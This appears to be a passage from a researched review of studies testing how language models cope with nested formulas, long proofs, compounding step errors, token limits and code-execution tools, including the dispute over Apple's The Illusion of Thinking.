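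No published test seems to have given deeply nested formulas to the strongest public models of December 2026 (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4). The newest models that researchers have tested at controlled depths are Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Sol 5.6, from earlier in the year. o1-preview's drop on the deepest formulas is two years old and doesn't show how any of these models would perform.

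### Small nested formulas

*Context Is Not Comprehension* (2025) tested ten models on ListOps problems, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The expressions had up to eight operations, each with at least four operands, and used numbers from 1 to 30. Nearly every reasoning model scored at or near 100%. When the same expressions were spread through a text of about 10,000 tokens, accuracy fell sharply. The operations hadn't changed, so the models must have had trouble finding the operands in the text or keeping track of them.

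A small reasoning model can also handle moderately deep formulas. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, which has eight billion parameters, on nested True/False expressions with AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one side is true). The expressions were full trees up to five levels deep, so the largest had 31 operations. With a chain of thought, the model's accuracy stayed above 98%. Without one, it scored 59% at depth five, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. If any error made the final answer wrong, 98% accuracy on 31 operations would mean getting more than 99.9% of the operations right.

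Chat models without this training did much worse, even when they wrote out their steps. Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested seven of them on arithmetic such as 3+7\*(6+5\*(2+5\*(3+3\*4))), at depths from one to eight. The last to fail, Qwen3 235B, got 17% right at depth eight. (They report 50 problems per level, but 17% of 50 is not a whole number, so that score may come from fewer problems.) On chains in which each result feeds into the next, GPT-4o Mini solved everything up to four steps and nothing from five steps on. Random slips can't explain such a sudden drop, since one extra step adds only one more chance of a slip, so something else must have changed at the fifth step.

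### Proofs and nested counting

Each proof in the deepest recent test works like a nested AND. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, generated small programs in Prolog, a programming language for logic. A typical rule is

```
p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X).
```

which means that p holds of X and Y if q holds of Y and X, and s holds of X. The model has to decide whether a query such as p(o1, o2) can be proved. To do so it replaces the query with the conditions in its rule, replaces those with the conditions in theirs, and so on down to a list of plain facts. Each condition has only one rule, so the model never has to choose between routes.

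Eight reasoning models were tested on 200 problems at each even depth from 0 to 22. Half the queries were provable, so guessing scores 50%. Most models were near that level beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with the best models until depth 12, but its accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16 and ended near chance. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20.

Depth was not the only thing that grew. A median program had 95 rules and 268 facts at depth 10, and about 2,400 rules and 6,400 facts at depth 22. To separate depth from length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran a second experiment in which queries of different depths were about the same program. These are the average scores of the four open models that they tested both ways:

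| Depth of the query | Program grows with depth | Same program at every depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

At depth 0 the model only has to find one fact, and its score fell 14 points when that fact was in a program of about 2,600 tokens. The score fell another 17 points from depth 0 to depth 10 in the same program. Length and depth therefore both matter. But a deeper query also depends on more rules and facts, so this experiment still doesn't separate the depth of a proof from the number of lookups it takes.

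How deep a model can go on one kind of problem depends partly on whether it was trained on that kind. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* tested six strong models on generated logic problems at depths from 4 to 32, with 30 problems per depth. All six got worse with depth, and GPT-4o was near random by depth 8. A four-billion-parameter model trained on these problems by reinforcement learning still solved 40% at depth 28. Of the six much larger models, only Qwen3.5-397B matched it.

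*CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) tested models on nested counting operations. For example, a model might have to count the ways to choose 7 of 10 items, then 5 of those 7, and then put 3 of the 5 in order, which is 120 × 21 × 60 = 151,200. Across 300 problems at each depth from one to four, accuracy fell substantially as depth increased. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 also got worse, but they declined less than the other models. The paper gives the accuracies at each depth only in a plot.

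This is weak evidence about deep evaluation, because four nested choices reduce to a product of about four numbers. Zhou and colleagues also limited each response to 4,096 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. The drop may come from cut-off answers or trouble with counting rules.

### Small errors over many steps

Small error rates compound over a long calculation. For example, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time would get all 23 operations right in the deepest logic formulas given to o1-preview only about 63% of the time.

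Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, fitted a constant accuracy per step to five models, none of them a reasoning model. In one task the model tracked seven variables, each holding a digit, through 5 to 50 updates. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the best fit was an accuracy of 98.7% per step:

| Number of updates | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prediction from 98.7% per step |
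|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.5% | 94% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 88% |
| 20 | 67.5% | 77% |
| 30 | 57.5% | 68% |
| 40 | 57.5% | 59% |
| 50 | 55.0% | 52% |

Each score comes from 40 problems, so differences of ten points could be due to chance. The curve fits less well on a second task, rearranging a 3×3 grid. The same model got 15% right after 45 steps, while its fitted rate predicts less than 4%.

The formula also gives a horizon, the number of steps at which a model's success rate falls to some chosen level. For a per-step accuracy p and a success rate of one half, the horizon is ln(0.5)/ln(p). What this means for nested expressions depends on their shape. A one-sided formula, such as (12+(3-(4+5))), adds one operation per level, while a full two-operand tree roughly doubles in size:

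| Accuracy per operation | Operations at a 50% success rate | Deepest one-sided formula | Deepest full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 34 | 34 levels | 5 levels |
| 99% | 69 | 69 levels | 6 levels |
| 99.9% | 693 | 693 levels | 9 levels |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 6,931 levels | 12 levels |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors can handle one-sided formulas ten times as deep, but full trees only about three levels deeper. A test that uses full trees and reports only depth can therefore make a large improvement in reliability look small.

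Accuracy sometimes falls faster with depth than a constant error rate per step would predict. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gave models a list of links and asked which items belong together (if A is linked to B and B to C, then A and C belong together). DeepSeek R1's error rate rose from about 0.04% at depth three to 0.78% at depth seven, which the study attributes to errors multiplying along the chain. A constant rate per step would have raised it only to about 0.09%. Either the model became less reliable per step as the chains got longer, or each extra link added more than one step of work, for instance because there were more wrong paths to rule out.

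### Chains that grow too long or stop too early

If a model recopies the rest of a fully bracketed formula after every reduction, the length of its text grows with the square of the number of operations. The model writes about 1,000 symbols for a formula with 23 operations and over two million for one with 1,023, the number in a full binary tree of depth ten.

An output limit of 64,000 tokens, which several of these studies used, leaves room for about 179 operations in this format if each symbol is one token. That is enough for a full tree of depth seven but not depth eight. A model could avoid the problem by writing only the results, as in "4+5=9, 3-9=-6, 12-6=6". That takes a few symbols per operation, so 1,023 operations would need several thousand tokens. But the model would then have to find its place in the original formula at every step, which recopying makes easy. Recursive models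 also keep the text manageable by giving each sub-expression its own short text.

Some models fail because they run out of tokens. In the Prolog experiment, the Qwen3.5 models often reached their limit before giving an answer, even at depth 10. The stronger models failed differently. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini averaged fewer than 20,000 of the 64,000 available output tokens at every depth. At depth 22, 20,000 tokens is little more than two for each rule and fact in the program, so these models can't have written out a full proof. As depth increased, several models answered "unprovable" more often, whether or not it was true.

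In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a different task, which they ran in April 2025. The model receives a grammar, a set of rules such as S → A B for expanding symbols into other symbols, and must decide whether the grammar can generate a given string. A derivation nests like an expression, but the string has no brackets, so the model also has to search for the right nesting. OpenAI's o3 scored 70.4% and o4-mini 59.2%, compared with 50% for guessing, and every model fell to about chance as the grammars approached 500 rules.

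As the strings got longer, the models' token use rose, peaked at roughly a tenth of the token limit, and then fell, though it should have grown faster than the length of the string. Petty and colleagues could read the chains of thought of the GPT-4.1 models, which are not reasoning models, and had GPT-5 classify them. On longer strings, these models switched from applying the rules to guessing from irrelevant features, such as the length of the string. The chains of o3 and o4-mini were hidden, but their token use fell in the same way, so Petty and colleagues infer that these models also began to guess.

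The models could hardly have worked through the largest problems in full. The work in a standard parsing algorithm grows with the number of rules times the cube of the string's length. That product is 100,000 for 100 rules and 10 symbols, and over 60 million for 500 rules and 50 symbols, which is more than any model can write. But token use peaked far below the limit, so the models had also stopped working through medium-sized problems that they might have had enough tokens to solve.

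### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) argued that reasoning models fail once problems become complex enough. It tested them on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2ᴺ - 1 moves. The others were a checkers puzzle, a block-stacking puzzle and River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

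Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3. They also tested o3-mini. On small puzzles the non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better, with fewer tokens. On medium ones the reasoning models were ahead. Beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to zero. Just before that point the reasoning models began to use fewer tokens, although they were far from their token limit. Giving them an explicit algorithm for the puzzle did not help. The researchers concluded that these models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

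Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment was at fault. (He credits most of the writing to Claude Opus.) He made three main objections:

- **Impossible puzzles.** With a boat that holds three, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple team had tested such cases and marked every answer wrong.
- **Long answers.** The models had to list every Tower of Hanoi move. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not for 13.
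- **Early stopping.** In one replication a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long", which suggests that it could have continued.

The first objection is correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examined both River Crossing and the Tower of Hanoi, states that a River Crossing puzzle with N pairs and a boat for k people can be solved only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k - 1. With a boat for three, that means at most five pairs. The paper calls the use of unsolvable puzzles a critical limitation of the original design. The scores of zero for six or more pairs are therefore not evidence about the models.

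Lawsen acknowledges that the second objection doesn't explain the Tower of Hanoi results. Most models failed before reaching nine disks, where the full list of moves would take about 5,000 tokens. He therefore relies on the third objection, that models stop before they need to.

Compounding errors could also explain much of the collapse. The number of moves doubles with each disk, so even a constant error rate makes accuracy fall off a cliff:

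| Disks | Moves | Tokens at ten per move | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0% | 2% |

Lawsen makes a similar calculation but rejects it because models can recognise their limits and adapt to them. I don't think that answers the point, because a model that notices its output is getting long still has to get hundreds of moves right. But slips alone would not make a model write less on larger puzzles, so something else must have contributed to the drop in token use.

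Both Shojaee and colleagues and Lawsen describe models that stop working through a puzzle with plenty of room left, and they mostly disagree about what to call it. Shojaee and colleagues call it a limit on reasoning, while Lawsen calls it a choice about the length of the answer. The distinction matters less for a nested expression, because the answer is a single value and a model that stops halfway through the reduction hasn't found it.

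### A missing procedure or a procedure carried out with errors?

As with o1-preview, accuracy alone can't settle this, but other observations can at least point one way.

In the Apple experiment, giving the models the procedure didn't help. This suggests that their difficulty lay in carrying out a long procedure, although a model might also fail to follow instructions that it could have worked out for itself.

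The kind of mistake also helps show whether a model is following the right procedure. In (12+(3-(4+5))), writing 4+5 = 8 is a slip, but computing 3-4 first ignores a bracket and would suggest that the model is using a wrong rule. Getting the same wrong answer on repeated attempts would also suggest a wrong rule, since slips should vary.

Zhou and colleagues found several recurring patterns in 208 of GPT-5.5's wrong answers. For example, when counting arrangements of repeated items around a circle, the model sometimes used the formula for a straight line, which made its count too large by a factor of n, the number of items. Errors like this come from using a wrong rule and can occur without any nesting. They differ from the errors that build up over hundreds of correct-looking steps, and a model could make both kinds.

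Chapra and colleagues compared each written step with the correct one and recorded where the first error occurred in each wrong solution. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that error came at step 17.7 on average when the model tracked variables, but at step 4.3 when it tracked alliances and rivalries among ten agents, where each new alliance can change the inferred relationships between many other pairs. The model got none of 20 problems right, whether or not it was told to restate the whole situation after every step.

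The same comparison shows that models can reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Across the benchmark, 14.5% of correct answers followed from steps that already contained an error. On the alliance task, more than half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct answers did, so even its 6.2% accuracy there overstates how often it reasoned correctly.

GPT-5.5 also gave right answers for wrong reasons in the Prolog experiment. At depth 22 it correctly called 84 queries unprovable but named the missing fact for only 34. When it wrongly called a query unprovable, it typically started correctly and then claimed that a fact was missing when it was in the program, according to the summaries of its reasoning. It appears to follow a sound procedure that breaks down partway. The evidence is indirect, though, because OpenAI shows only a summary of the model's reasoning and the researchers used GPT-5.5 to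 classify most of the summaries.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's full chains are public. At the same depth, it wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries. It also rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable ones, but only 11% of those chains mentioned the missing fact. At that depth the model answered "no" almost regardless of the program, so its answers no longer show whether it has a procedure.

### What tools change

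A model that can run code doesn't have to carry out the steps itself. For ListOps, a short Python program is enough:

```
RULES = {"MIN": min, "MAX": max, "SM": lambda xs: sum(xs) % 10}

def value(e):
    if isinstance(e, int):
        return e
    op, *args = e
    return RULES[op](value(a) for a in args)
```

The function implements the two-line definition of an expression's value. Given ("MIN", ("MAX", 2, 4), 3), it returns 3. It works without mistakes at any depth in principle, and at several hundred levels on Python's default settings.

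*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) provides the clearest test of the difference. Its task is to reconstruct a hidden formula term by term. Each term has its own on/off switch and three of 12 input bits, and it equals 1 when the switch is on and all three bits are 1. The formula outputs 1 when an odd number of terms equal 1. The model receives the first g terms and 32 examples of inputs and outputs, and has to name the three bits in the next term from 220 possibilities. To find them, it has to work out what the known terms contribute to each example and cancel that out.

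| Model | Code execution | 15 known terms | 127 known terms | 255 known terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 6 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 10 of 10 | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Sol 5.6 | No | 10 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Sol 5.6 | Yes | 10 of 10 | 50 of 50 | 44 of 46 |

(Four more of Sol's requests ended in server errors.)

Koplow and colleagues call the number of known terms the depth, but the terms don't depend on each other, so adding more increases the work without increasing the nesting. With 127 known terms, about half of them switched on in each example, there are roughly 2,000 checks to make. If any wrong check spoiled the answer, a success rate of 3% would correspond to getting about 99.8% of the checks right. The same accuracy per check predicts a success rate of about 66% with 15 terms, close to Opus 4.8's result and below Sol's.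 The drop in accuracy is therefore roughly what one would expect from a model that uses the right method but makes a mistake about once in 600 checks.

In a further experiment, two smaller models, Qwen3 Thinking with 4 and 30 billion parameters, could write a correct program but could not carry out its steps themselves. After a model had solved a problem with 31 known terms by writing and running a program, the researchers switched off code execution and gave it the next problem, with the working program and its output still in the text. The models scored 0.2% and 0.4%, about the chance level, and three rounds of revision didn't help.

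In a similar test, reported in his reply to the Apple study, Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models wrote the program with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. This is good evidence that they could express the procedure, but weaker evidence that they could work it out, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and they may have memorised the program. It doesn't show that they could make the 32,767 moves in text.

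*Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) reports that arithmetic accuracy also holds up better as problems grow when models write executable expressions than when they use chain of thought. The study compared how fast accuracy fell only on problems with two to four operations, because several chain-of-thought curves were close to zero beyond that. Accuracy near zero can't fall much further, so including harder problems would have made chain of thought look less sensitive to complexity than it is.

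Delegating the work to a program takes little computation. SWI-Prolog, an ordinary interpreter, took about half a second to settle even the largest proofs that GPT-5.5 got wrong. In the term-by-term experiment, the 30-billion-parameter model often used fewer tokens with code execution than without it, because a short program replaced a long calculation. The 4-billion-parameter model usually needed several rounds of running its program and fixing it. Program errors tend to be easier to find than errors in a long calculation, because running the program on a small example often exposes them.
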